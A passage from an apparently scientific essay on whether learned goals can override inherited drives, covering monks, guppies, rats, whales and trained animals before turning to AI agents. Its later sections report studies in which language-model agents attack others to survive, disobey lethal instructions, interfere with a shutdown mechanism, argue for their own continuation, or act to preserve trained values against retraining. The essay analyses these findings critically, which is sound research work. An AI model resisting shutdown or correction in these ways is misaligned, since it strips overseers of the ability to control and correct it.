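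The result for marriage payments was much weaker. Šaffa and colleagues expected more celibacy where families had to pay substantial wealth when a child married. The probability that the effect ran in this direction was 67 per cent, and only 54 per cent in Europe and Asia alone, barely above chance. Among 44 societies with celibacy, having monks was associated with payments by the groom's family (93 per cent probability) and, less certainly, having nuns was associated with payments by the bride's family (76 per cent). Many of these societies had both monks and nuns, which makes the two patterns hard to separate.

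Šaffa and colleagues didn't measure sibling competition. They assumed that marriage and inheritance customs affect it and that it leads to celibacy. Religion could also explain at least part of the pattern, since Christianity could have brought both monogamy and monasteries to the same places. When the researchers estimated the effect of marriage customs separately for each religion, it was weak and uncertain in all of them. They also treated celibacy as absent wherever ethnographers hadn't mentioned it, though they argue that monasteries are hard to overlook.

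A perfect match between celibacy and marriage customs would indirectly support the Tibetan findings, by showing that celibacy occurs where the theory predicts it should be useful. It wouldn't show that celibate people's families had more descendants, because this study didn't count children.

### The monk and his family

None of these studies measured the monks' sexual desire. Most boys who enter a monastery at eight presumably feel it later, and those who keep their vows restrain an evolved drive. It is less clear that a learned goal restrains it, since separation from women and fear of exclusion might be enough. A monk who still felt desire and could leave without penalty, but stayed for religious reasons, would be much better evidence of an override. As leaving becomes more common, researchers may be able to find such men and interview them.

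If the monk keeps his vow, he has no children, and his brother's extra children probably don't make up for this in his inclusive fitness, even on the reply's favourable figures. He gives up 0.45 children, or 0.45 × ½ = 0.23 copies of his genome. His brother has 0.64 more children, which add 0.64 × ¼ = 0.16 copies. On the same figures, his parents gain slightly but he loses, and his loss is larger if younger brothers eventually have more children than the survey recorded.

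The effect on the family's fitness remains unsettled. Monks' brothers seem to have more children, which probably offsets some of the loss and might offset all of it. Their families may also live longer. Zhou and colleagues (2025) followed 713 people aged 50 or over for about seven years and found that those with a monk in the household had a 69 per cent lower risk of death. But only 54 people died, and households that sent a son to the monastery may have been healthier to begin with.

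The closure of the monasteries could provide a better test, because for about 20 years parents couldn't make their sons monks. Researchers could compare two-son families whose younger son reached the usual age for becoming a monk during the closure with those whose younger son reached it after the monasteries reopened, and count grandchildren once both sons were past the age of having children. This would avoid comparing parents who chose to send a son with parents who chose not to, though researchers would have to allow for the hardship and political upheaval of the closure years.

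## Can learned preferences beat inherited ones in other animals?

Researchers can choose what an animal learns and then test whether it overrides an inherited preference. They can't do this with people, because they can't assign boys to monasteries at random or control everything their teachers tell them. The animal experiments are also relevant to Dawkins's claim that only humans can rebel against their genes.

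Many animals learn from one another. In *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, Whitehead, Laland and colleagues (2019) use "culture" broadly to mean any tradition, which they define as a behaviour that members of a community share and that depends on social learning. They report examples in insects, fishes, birds and mammals. Fruit flies may also have culture in this sense. *Early in life effects and heredity* describes experiments in which female flies learned from other females to prefer a certain type of male, and the preference persisted along chains of small groups longer than chance would predict.

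Most animal traditions seem to help animals satisfy their drives. For example, animals may learn from each other where to feed or which predators to avoid. To test whether a learned preference can override an inherited one, researchers need a case where the two conflict, and the best-known case involves a small fish.

### Orange males and popular males

Female guppies from the Paria River in Trinidad inherit a preference for males with more orange on their bodies. They may also copy one another, becoming more likely to choose a male because another female has chosen him. Dugatkin (1996) set these two influences against each other in *Interface between culturally based preferences and genetic preferences*.

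When females had nobody to copy, they almost always chose the more orange of two males. Dugatkin then let a female watch a second female, the model, whom he had positioned so that she appeared to have chosen the duller male. Afterward, he tested which male the watching female preferred.

When the males differed by about 12 or 24 per cent in their amount of orange, females consistently preferred the duller male, whom they had seen with the model. When the difference was about 40 per cent, females preferred the more orange male despite what they had seen.

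A simple sum shows what this implies. Let s be the attraction that a male gains from having been seen with another female, d the difference in orange, and a the attraction of each percentage point of that difference. A female should choose the duller male if:

s > a × d

Female guppies followed another female's apparent choice over their own preference for orange when the two males differed in orange by 24 per cent, but not when they differed by 40 per cent. Seeing one other female's apparent choice therefore offset a difference in orange of somewhere between 24 and 40 per cent. This estimate assumes that attraction rises in proportion to orange, which may not be true. Even if it isn't, whether learning or instinct prevailed depended on how much the males differed in orange.

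A similar result comes from a related fish, the sailfin molly, whose females prefer larger males. According to *Aesthetic preference for artificially selected color variant affects mate choice copying behavior*, Klaudia Witte and Michael Ryan found that females copied a model female's choice when two males were similar in length, but still chose the larger male when the model was beside a much smaller one.

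### Do guppies really copy?

Dugatkin's experiment is informative only if female guppies copy each other's mate choices, and several laboratories have failed to find that they do. The psychologist Bennett Galef points out in *Social Influences on the Mate Choices of Male and Female Japanese Quail* (2008) that female guppies elsewhere don't seem to behave like Dugatkin's, and he suspects that some unknown variable affects whether they copy.

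Galef also doubts much of the evidence from the wild. The idea of mate copying came from birds that gather at display grounds, where a few males get most of the matings. At one ground, one male white-bearded manakin got 330 of 438 matings. Females might be copying one another, but they might also independently prefer the same male, or the place where he displays, for reasons that human observers can't see.

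Brooks (1996), in *Copying and the repeatability of mate choice*, tested whether female guppies from a feral population in Durban, South Africa, copy each other's mate choices. He ran 40 trials in which a female first chose between two males and then saw a larger female beside the one she had liked less. Most females stuck to their original choice. They spent more time with the less preferred male in the second test than in the first, but this also happened in trials without the larger female.

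We should expect this increase by chance. A female who happens to linger near one male in the first test will usually linger less in the second, so an experiment without a control group could mistake the change for copying. Chance can't explain Dugatkin's result this way, because it wouldn't make females consistently prefer the duller male. Brooks also found that females were no more likely to change their minds when the males looked alike, although Dugatkin's results suggest they should be. But if these females weren't copying at all, we wouldn't expect the males' similarity to matter.

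Vukomanovic and Rodd (2007), in *Size-Dependent Female Mate Copying in the Guppy (Poecilia reticulata)*, show how much the answer depends on the measure. Each female watched two males for ten minutes while another female, the model, was beside one of them. She then had ten minutes to swim freely. The males were brothers, who look alike, so she had little besides the model's presence to distinguish them.

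Dugatkin counted a female as preferring a male if she spent more than half of that time within 13 centimetres of him. Of 13 large females, 11 copied a large model, and a result that lopsided would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Small females copied large models in 8 of 10 trials, which was not quite statistically significant. Neither group reliably copied small models. This makes sense if size indicates age and older females are better judges of males.

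A stricter criterion counts as the female's choice the first male she stays within 2.5 centimetres of for 15 seconds in a row. By this measure, 10 of 14 large females copied a large model, and chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about 18 per cent of the time. Vukomanovic and Rodd also tried a version that required 25 seconds. Only one of their 12 comparisons (four pairings of females, each judged by three criteria) was significant. The sample was too small for the negative results to rule out copying, but one positive result in 12 is weak support for it.

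White, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *'Sociability' affects the intensity of mate-choice copying in female guppies, Poecilia reticulata*, used a more sensitive design that compared each female with herself. After seeing a model beside the male they had liked less, 11 females spent an average of 119 seconds longer with him than before, compared with 6 seconds longer when there was no model. Six of the 11 ended up preferring him. Females who spent more time near other guppies in a separate test also copied more. If individuals differ this much, a laboratory could miss the effect by chance testing unsociable fish.

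White and colleagues also note that one laboratory followed Dugatkin's procedure closely and found no copying, and that two others found that females avoided males they had seen mating.

The evidence for copying is better in other species. *A meta-analysis of factors influencing the strength of mate-choice copying in animals* (Davies, Lewis and Dougherty, 2020) pooled 58 studies and found that animals are more likely to copy a rival's choice than to avoid it. Galef's experiments on Japanese quail ruled out several other explanations. A female quail spent more time with a male after watching him mate, but not if a screen had blocked her view, so mating hadn't simply made him more attractive. She preferred him even after he changed places with the other male, and a video of him mating had about the same effect as seeing it live.

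Galef also found that females mated most with the male they had chosen to stay near, which supports using time spent near a male as a measure of preference. They laid more fertilised eggs after mating with a male they had watched mate with another female. These birds had gone against their own earlier choices, but the experiments didn't show that those choices were inherited. None of these later guppy and quail studies repeated Dugatkin's test of copying against the preference for orange males, so his central result is plausible but much less secure than its fame suggests.

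### What did the guppy override?

If Dugatkin's result is correct, the female learned which male to prefer by watching another female, and she acted on that preference while her inherited one was presumably active, since the more orange male was still in view. She would then meet the first three tests for an override, at least for the few minutes that the experiment lasted.

The fourth test is harder because a tendency to copy other females is probably inherited too. One evolved tendency may therefore have outweighed another, with experience only determining which male it favoured. The female also did not resist her sexual drive, since she still wanted a mate and chose a different one. Her behaviour is closer to choosing a restaurant on friends' advice than to fasting.

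It is also unclear whether copying reduces a female's genetic fitness. Heavy infection with a common parasite dulls a male's orange spots, so a female who ignores colour could pick a sick mate. But an older female may have noticed something that a younger one would miss, and copying her gives the younger one more time to feed or hide from predators. Davies and colleagues say the fitness benefits of copying have been difficult to measure.

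### Food that companions have eaten

Galef is better known for his work on rats, which learn from one another what to eat. In experiments that he and Stephen Wigmore published in 1983, one rat ate food flavoured with cocoa or cinnamon and then spent time with a second rat, which had eaten neither. When the second rat was later offered both foods, it preferred the one its companion had eaten. Later work traced the effect to the smell of the food together with carbon disulphide, a substance in rats' breath.

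In 1986 Galef tested whether such meetings could change a stronger preference. Rats that become ill after eating a new food will usually avoid it afterwards, sometimes after a single meal. But many of Galef's rats ate such a food again after meeting companions that had recently eaten it. Social influence had overridden a powerful aversion that was itself learned. Rats inherit the ability to learn from illness, but these rats had come to dislike that particular food because of one bad meal.

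The same paper gives better evidence that learning can oppose something inherited. Galef found that companions could also influence choices that depended on a food's taste or on the appetite for salt, which rats develop without being taught when they lack sodium. In 1989 he reported that rats developed a greater preference for food containing cayenne pepper, whose burn rats, like people, dislike at first, if their companions had eaten it. But eating more of the peppery food doesn't mean that they preferred it to plain food, and a slightly unpleasant meal still satisfies hunger.

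Rats have good reason to trust their companions, because a companion's survival after eating a food is some evidence that the food is safe. But they seem to trust too much. Galef and his colleagues found that rats didn't learn to avoid a food when a companion had eaten it and become ill. Boyd and Richerson describe this kind of credulity in humans.

Erica van de Waal, Christèle Borgeaud and Andrew Whiten studied a similar conflict in wild vervet monkeys in South Africa (*Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions*, 2013). They gave four groups, 109 monkeys in all, trays of maize dyed pink and blue. They made the pink maize bitter for two groups and the blue maize bitter for the other two. The monkeys soon ate only the colour that wasn't bitter.

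Months later, the researchers offered both colours without the bitter taste. The groups kept to their old colours, and 26 of 27 infants who had never tasted the bitter maize ate the same colour as their mothers. During the study, ten males moved to a group that preferred the other colour. Nine of them switched to the local colour when they first fed there without a higher-ranking monkey nearby. The exception was a male who had taken the top rank in his new group.

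The immigrant males had learned from experience that one colour of maize was bitter, but they ate it after seeing others do so. Social learning displaced an earlier lesson, as it had with the rats and the food that had made them ill. The dislike of bitterness is inherited, but the maize was no longer bitter, so the males had no bad taste to endure once they tried it. They may have been conforming to the group or reasonably concluding that the local maize was different. A harder test would leave the local colour slightly bitter for the newcomers and measure how long they kept eating it.

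### The killer whales of Pedder Bay

If an animal starved rather than eat food its group had taught it to reject, that would be much closer to a hunger strike. In 1970 a team working for Sealand of the Pacific, an aquarium in British Columbia, trapped five killer whales in Pedder Bay, near Victoria. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the whales refused all the herring, salmon and ling cod their captors offered.

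After 24 days the team moved two females, Chimo and Nootka, to the aquarium. The other three stayed in the bay and still did not eat. By day 60 their ribs were starting to show, and on day 75 one of the two females left there charged the net, got stuck and drowned. A few days later the male took a salmon, called out and carried it to the surviving female. The two held it between them, circled the bay and ate half each. They accepted fish for the next four and a half months, until activists sank the nets one night and they escaped.

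Chimo and Nootka had started eating earlier, also with a whale's help. Haida, a male already living at the aquarium, pushed a herring through a net to each of them, and they later took fish from the staff. Haida belonged to a population that lives almost entirely on salmon. The captured whales belonged to another, which hunts seals, sea lions and other mammals, though nobody involved knew at the time that there were two kinds of killer whale. The herring was probably the first fish that either female had eaten.

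The whales' diet is at least partly a tradition. It may also be partly genetic, since Whitehead and colleagues report that genes involved in digestion differ between mammal-eating and fish-eating killer whales. But the survivors lived on fish for months, so their bodies could evidently cope with it.

At least two explanations for why these whales nearly starved are simpler than loyalty to their culture. One is stress. On the first night, the captors kept the whales away from the net by banging on the hulls of their boats and dropping explosives into the water. The whales then spent weeks confined to a small bay. Fear can suppress appetite, so they may not have felt much hunger to resist. The other explanation is that they didn't recognise fish as food, just as a person raised in a city might go hungry in a forest full of edible roots without having any objection to eating them.

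The way the fasts ended somewhat supports the second explanation. The three surviving females began to eat when another whale brought them the kind of fish they had refused from people, as if it had shown them that the fish was food. The male fits less well, because he took his salmon from the captors, though he ate none of it until he had carried it to the female. Stress also remains possible, since a companion might have calmed the females. The captors could have distinguished stress from the other explanations by offering seal meat. Whales that ate it but refused salmon would have been hungry but either attached to their usual diet or unaware that salmon was food. Whales that refused both would probably have been too distressed to eat.

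Even if the whales knew that fish was food, all four survivors stopped refusing it. The three females did so after another whale gave them fish, and for two of them that whale was a stranger from a fish-eating population. A rule against eating fish should have been harder to break. The fast put the whales' genetic fitness at risk, and one female died, but the pair that escaped did well. The female had at least three calves and was last seen in 2009, and the male lived until at least 1992.

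### When training gives way to instinct

Keller and Marian Breland, who had worked with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, used his methods to train animals for shows and advertisements. By 1961 they had trained thousands of animals of 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, published that year, the Brelands described how some well-trained behaviours deteriorated even though they kept rewarding them.

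The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. It could do this with one coin, but when it had to deposit two, it held on to them, rubbed them together and dipped them into the box without letting go. Raccoons handle some of their natural prey in a similar way. The Brelands also taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank". The pigs learned quickly and worked eagerly for weeks, then began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about two metres, and could no longer earn enough food.

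The Brelands suspected at first that the pigs weren't hungry enough. But when they made the pigs hungrier, the rooting grew stronger. They called the pattern instinctive drift, in which learned behaviour shifts towards the inherited behaviour that an animal uses to get food, even when the shift delays the food or prevents the animal from getting it.

The pigs had learned to carry wooden coins because it brought food, so hunger supported both the training and the rooting. The conflict was between two ways of getting a meal rather than between a learned goal and hunger, so this isn't a simple reversal of the guppy experiment, even though inheritance seems to have defeated learning. Learning also contributed to the misbehaviour. Pigs don't normally root at wooden coins, and later experiments with rats suggest that animals begin to treat a token like food after it has repeatedly preceded food.

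Instinctive drift does limit what training can achieve. Rewarding an action may not be enough to maintain it if the reward also triggers an inherited response that interferes with the action. Early success can also mislead, since the pigs' training would have seemed to work to anyone who saw only their first weeks. The same caution applies to the guppies, because Dugatkin tested them soon after they had watched the model.

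### Can animals wait without words?

Human restraint seems to depend on being able to think about a goal that isn't present, and people often use words to do so. But restraint doesn't require language or culture. Experiments on delayed rewards show that many other animals can refuse food in front of them to get something better later.

In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), Alexandra Schnell and colleagues gave six cuttlefish a choice between eating a piece of raw prawn immediately and waiting for a live shrimp, which they preferred. The longest each would wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. When they could see the shrimp but had learned they would never get it, they took the prawn without waiting, so they weren't simply slow to eat. Cuttlefish hatch without parents to teach them and have nothing like language.

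Chimpanzees sometimes wait longer than people. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience* (2007), Alexandra Rosati and colleagues offered chimpanzees and university students a choice between two pieces of food immediately and six after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited in 72 per cent of trials and the students in 19 per cent. The students could buy a snack later and were more willing to wait for money, so the result doesn't mean that chimpanzees are more patient in general.

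Chimpanzees can also make waiting easier by distracting themselves. Theodore Evans and Michael Beran (2007) let sweets pile up in a container for as long as a chimpanzee left them alone. The animals generally held out longer when they had toys, and they played with the toys more when the sweets were within reach than when they weren't. Researchers had taught some of these chimpanzees to use symbols, but none of them needed symbols to distract themselves.

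These experiments show that animals can restrain themselves, but not that a learned goal can override a drive. A cuttlefish that refuses prawn to get shrimp is still acting on hunger, since it wants to eat both. A dog that obeys its owner's command to leave a sausage on the floor is a closer case, because it has learned a rule that keeps it from eating. But the dog may expect a reward or fear a scolding, and it might well eat the sausage when the owner leaves the room, in which case it would fail the fourth test.

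Animals can show restraint without language, but symbols may extend it. Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson (1995) let a chimpanzee point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the other dish to the one that had pointed. To get more sweets, it had to point to the smaller amount. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount, even after many trials. They had already learned the meaning of written numerals, and when Boysen and Berntson replaced the sweets with numerals, the animals began to choose the smaller number and so received more. When the sweets were brought back, the chimpanzees again pointed to the larger amount.

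The chimpanzees had therefore learned the rule but couldn't follow it while looking at the food. With numerals, they could tell how much food was at stake without being tempted to reach for it. Words could help a hunger striker in a similar way, because he can think of a meal as surrender even when it is in front of him.

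## Do artificial agents acquire goals that beat the ones built into them?

Nobody can look inside a guppy and separate what it inherited from what it learned. With software, researchers can record what an agent started with and every change that learning made. But software doesn't get hungry, so they first have to decide what stands in for an evolved drive. There are three candidates:

- A reward function that evolved in a simulation. A reward function is the rule that scores an agent's outcomes and drives its learning.
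- A reward function that designers wrote, such as one point for every coin in a video game.
- A disposition that training left behind, such as a language model's tendency to argue against its own shutdown.

Only the evolved reward function is a close counterpart to hunger. Selection among the agent's ancestors shaped it, the agent has it from birth, and it guides learning for life. A designer's reward function reflects what a person wanted and often operates only during training. A language model's dispositions are themselves learned, so if one conflicts with an instruction, the conflict is between earlier training and a later request.

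### A simulation in which goals evolved

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes the classic attempt to evolve a reward function, which dates from 1991. It examined whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. The agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. An agent died if it ran out of energy or a predator caught it, and it could reproduce once it had stored enough energy. Nobody scored the agents; those that lived long enough to breed passed on their genes, with some mutations.

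Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain how these agents learned. Each had two small neural networks, one to evaluate its situation and one to choose its actions. At every step:

1. The evaluation network gave the agent's situation a score. Its connections came from the agent's genes and never changed during its life.
2. The agent compared this score with the one from the step before.
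3. If the score had risen, learning made the last action more likely in similar situations. If it had fallen, learning made that action less likely.
4. The action network, which learning had just adjusted, chose one of four directions.

Selection determined what the agents learned to seek by shaping the evaluation network. Suppose the network scores a place near a plant at 0.5 and a place right beside it at 0.7. When an agent moves closer, the score rises by 0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to approach plants. If a mutation made the network give high scores to places near predators, the agent would learn to approach predators instead, and would probably die before it had many offspring.

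Ackley and Littman compared populations that had both learning and evolution with populations that had only one of them. Populations with both lasted longest before dying out, those with learning alone lasted nearly as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. But the original work included no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, ending a run if its population was still alive after 2,000 steps.

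| Type of agent | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random connections | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The three main versions ranked in the same order as in 1991. With so many trials, the 60-step gap between the top two is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps gave it too little time.

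The success of learning alone is more surprising, because selection had not shaped what those agents scored as good. Almost any learning may help an agent that would otherwise keep walking into a wall and losing health. The type of controller also mattered. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules, agents with learning alone lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the neural agents with both learning and evolution. The simulation therefore only modestly supports the idea that agents need well-adapted inherited goals.

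### Could these agents override what they inherited?

Learning could change the behaviour these agents were born with. For example, an agent whose genes made it avoid plants could learn to approach them. But it learned only from its inherited evaluation network, so any such change served an inherited goal. Ackley and Littman designed the agents this way, so their simulation can illustrate the view that learned behaviour always serves evolved drives, but it can't be evidence for it.

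The inherited goals did lose influence in another way. Mitchell and Forrest report that early in a run, the genes that gave high scores to places near food hardly varied across the population, while the genes for the agents' initial behaviour varied more. The pattern later reversed, because by then agents were born with a tendency to approach food and it mattered less whether they also scored it highly.

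If learning a behaviour helps organisms survive, those that learn it fastest leave the most offspring, and genes that supply part of the behaviour from birth can spread. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed why it can work, using a simple model of a network with 20 connections in which only one of about a million possible settings was useful. Genes could fix a connection or leave it for the network to guess during its life. A network born with ten correct connections and ten open ones has one chance in 1,024 of getting the rest right on each guess. With 1,000 guesses, it succeeds about 62 per cent of the time. Without learning, the ten correct connections would have given it no advantage. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, evolution found the complete setting only when the networks could learn.

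Ackley and Littman also described an effect they called shielding. Once agents behave well from birth, a harmful mutation in the evaluation network does less damage, so selection is slower to remove it. They used shielding to help explain why one successful population eventually died out. The population's inherited goals had deteriorated, even though no learned goal had opposed them.

### Why evolution might reward opening empty boxes

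A reward function that evolution has designed well need not reward fitness itself. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues looked for the reward function that would lead a learning agent to the highest fitness. The agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped a moment after the agent opened it, so the agent had to eat at once. The agent's fitness was the number of times it ate.

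Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions and averaged the results over 200 simulated environments. The best one rewarded the agent for eating and, when it was hungry, for opening a box, whereas the most obvious candidates rewarded only eating. It gave 0.3 or 0.7 points for eating, depending on whether one or both boxes were open, and 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box.

The reason is clearest in a version where the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. Agents with the best reward function for that version opened the empty boxes anyway and learned where they were and how to reach them. When food appeared, these agents were ready to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. When reward depended only on eating, agents mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents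 ate less because they didn't stop to eat.

Singh and colleagues included functions that rewarded only eating in their search, so the best reward function they found could not have done worse than those. The experiment showed that it did better, and why. The size of the advantage depended on the agent's limits, since an agent with unlimited time could probably have learned to use both boxes from the reward for eating alone. They had also chosen how quickly the boxes closed so that moving between them would be worthwhile.

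The agent was following a built-in reward in the first half of its life, though someone who watched only that half might think it had acquired a goal unrelated to survival. Animal behavior can be misleading in the same way. Singh and colleagues mention that hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Such a rat acts against hunger and pain, but curiosity is probably an evolved drive too, so its behavior would fail the fourth test for an override.

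In the other simulations, each agent's reward function stayed the same for life, but Bailey (2025) simulated agents whose reward function could change from within. These agents abandoned a harmful behaviour that had earned them reward at first. This is more like a lasting change in desire than restraint, and Bailey's simulation comes closest to showing a learned goal replacing a built-in one. However, the agents could do this only because Bailey designed them with a changeable reward function, whereas most people can't adjust their hunger so directly.

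### The agents that ran past the coin

An agent may learn to pursue something other than the goal its designers rewarded, if doing so also earned reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, describes one of the best-known examples, from 2022. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agents often ran past it to the end. They had kept their skill at jumping over obstacles but used it to reach the wrong place.

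In another of their games, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then provided more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys even after they had enough to open every chest.

During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so nothing favoured one over the other. When the agents later ran past the coin, they weren't resisting any pull towards it, so they fail the second test and did not override the goal their designers gave them. Their mistake is more like the human taste for sugar, since both involve following an old cue in new surroundings, although whether human evolution can tell us how AI systems will behave is a separate question. The mistake became much less common when the coin was somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels.

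In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues described an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it had a partner that knew the order, so it could do well by following. They then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and lost points. Like Galef's rats, which kept eating what a sick companion had eaten, it relied on a way of learning from others that had usually worked.

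Researchers trained these agents from scratch on simple games. Language models have already learned from a very wide range of text before they start a task, so we can't infer from the 2022 results how often a language model will pursue the wrong goal.

### Survival against an assigned task

A more direct test is to give a language model a task that it can complete only by risking its own survival in a simulation. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) did this with eight models in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, using a version of Sugarscape, a well-known simulation in which agents compete for food. Each model controlled an agent on a 30 × 30 grid. The agent used 2 units of energy when it moved and 1 when it stayed still, and it died when it ran out. It could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompts described the surroundings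 and possible actions but included no instruction to survive.

In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told the agents to fetch treasure along a route that was either safe or led through lethal poison. In another, they placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food, so an agent could prolong its life only by taking energy from the other. They ran this second experiment with both the ordinary prompt and one that presented the situation as a game.

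| Model | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, lethal route | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
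| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% | 50% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami emphasise that obedience fell from 100 to 33 per cent. This happened in three models, but three others obeyed every time. Some models also shared energy instead of attacking when food ran out. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 83 per cent of trials with the ordinary prompt and in all of them with the "game" prompt.

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials of each kind, so the rates are imprecise. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt and in one of six with the "game" prompt, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The fall in obedience is more convincing, because three models went from obeying in all six trials to obeying in two. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, so these rates may not apply to current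 ones.

If the models had a general survival instinct, those that attacked to stay alive should also have avoided the poison. Only GPT-4o clearly did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but entered the poison every time it was told to, while GPT-4.1-mini usually avoided the poison but never attacked. These results look more like eight models responding differently to two situations than one instinct that varies in strength.

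Masumori and Ikegami also measured hesitation. On the lethal route, GPT-4o averaged 11.0 on this measure, whereas the three models that always obeyed averaged between 0.2 and 1.7. The obedient models therefore showed little sign of a wish to survive, and may simply have followed the instruction without having to override an opposing motive.

### Do the models imitate human writing?

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. People wrote most of this text, and it includes many characters who try to stay alive. A model that has learned how such stories continue may make an agent behave like those characters when it is running low on energy. One agent's message to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive", could have come from science fiction.

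On this explanation, the models have picked up a trace of human drives from what people wrote about those drives. Survival, an evolved drive in humans, would then be a learned goal in a language model. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. GPT-4o's lower rate of attack in the "game" version seems to fit this explanation, since a different kind of story should lead to different behaviour, but an agent that valued its survival might also attack less if it concluded that nobody could die.

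The same doubt applies to reproduction. In a world with plenty of food, agents controlled by GPT-4o-mini multiplied rapidly without being told to, and Masumori and Ikegami suggest that they had an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But reproduction was one of the actions the agents could choose, and a model may choose it because the name suggests something living things are supposed to do. The researchers could test this by giving the action a meaningless name and describing only what it requires and what it does. If the agents then stopped reproducing, the original name would have been responsible.

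Other researchers have asked models about shutdown directly. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) treats a model's pleas for its own survival as a kind of hallucination, which occurs when a prompt calls for something the model lacks, such as a life to lose. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) had a small model choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios, but cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive or intention to survive.

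The same paper cites two findings that complicate the explanation from human text. In 2023, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its learning. So pre-training is probably not the whole cause. In a 2026 study, some models with access to software tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The assigned goal alone could explain this interference, because a model that has been switched off can't finish its work. The poison experiment is a better test of a survival motive because obedience and survival required different actions.

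Developers can also deliberately train a model to favor its own preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from examples to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. One of them, acting as a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts, argued for its own continuation. A separate model judging the conversation gave it 8 out of 10 for self-preservation but found no refusal or deception. The models learned to argue from lost context, working relationships and unfinished work, as a human employee might. This shows how easily training can teach a model the language of self-preservation.

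Models also sometimes act to preserve values from earlier training when later training could change those values. A disposition from training can therefore influence behaviour after developers have begun to train for something else. Both sides of this conflict are learned, though, so it doesn't show a learned goal overriding anything like hunger.

### Conventions among language models

People usually learn from their community the goals that lead them to fast or take vows. Language models can also influence one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) tested whether groups of models would develop shared conventions without anyone coordinating them.

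The researchers put between 24 and 200 agents in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. In each round, both agents chose a name from the same list, such as a letter of the alphabet. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its own recent rounds but knew nothing about the rest of the group. Even so, groups came to agree on one name. Each agent could affect what many others chose over repeated meetings, unlike in a chain of people who each teach the next.

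Groups often settled on some names more than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. The preference arose as agents responded to one another's choices, so testing agents one at a time would not have revealed it. When Ashery and colleagues added enough agents that always used a different name, the whole group switched. The number needed varied widely between models.

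These experiments are good evidence that groups of language models can form and change conventions, but the conventions affected the agents' labels, not their goals. Even when agents switched to a new name, they were still trying to score points by matching their partners. Choosing "M" instead of "Q" was a way to do that, much as saying "sneakers" is a way to talk like one's neighbours.

The games also did not change the model itself. Each agent knew the group's preferred name only from the record of its recent rounds, and without that record it would have had no reason to prefer the name. A person, by contrast, may keep a monastery's values for decades after leaving it.

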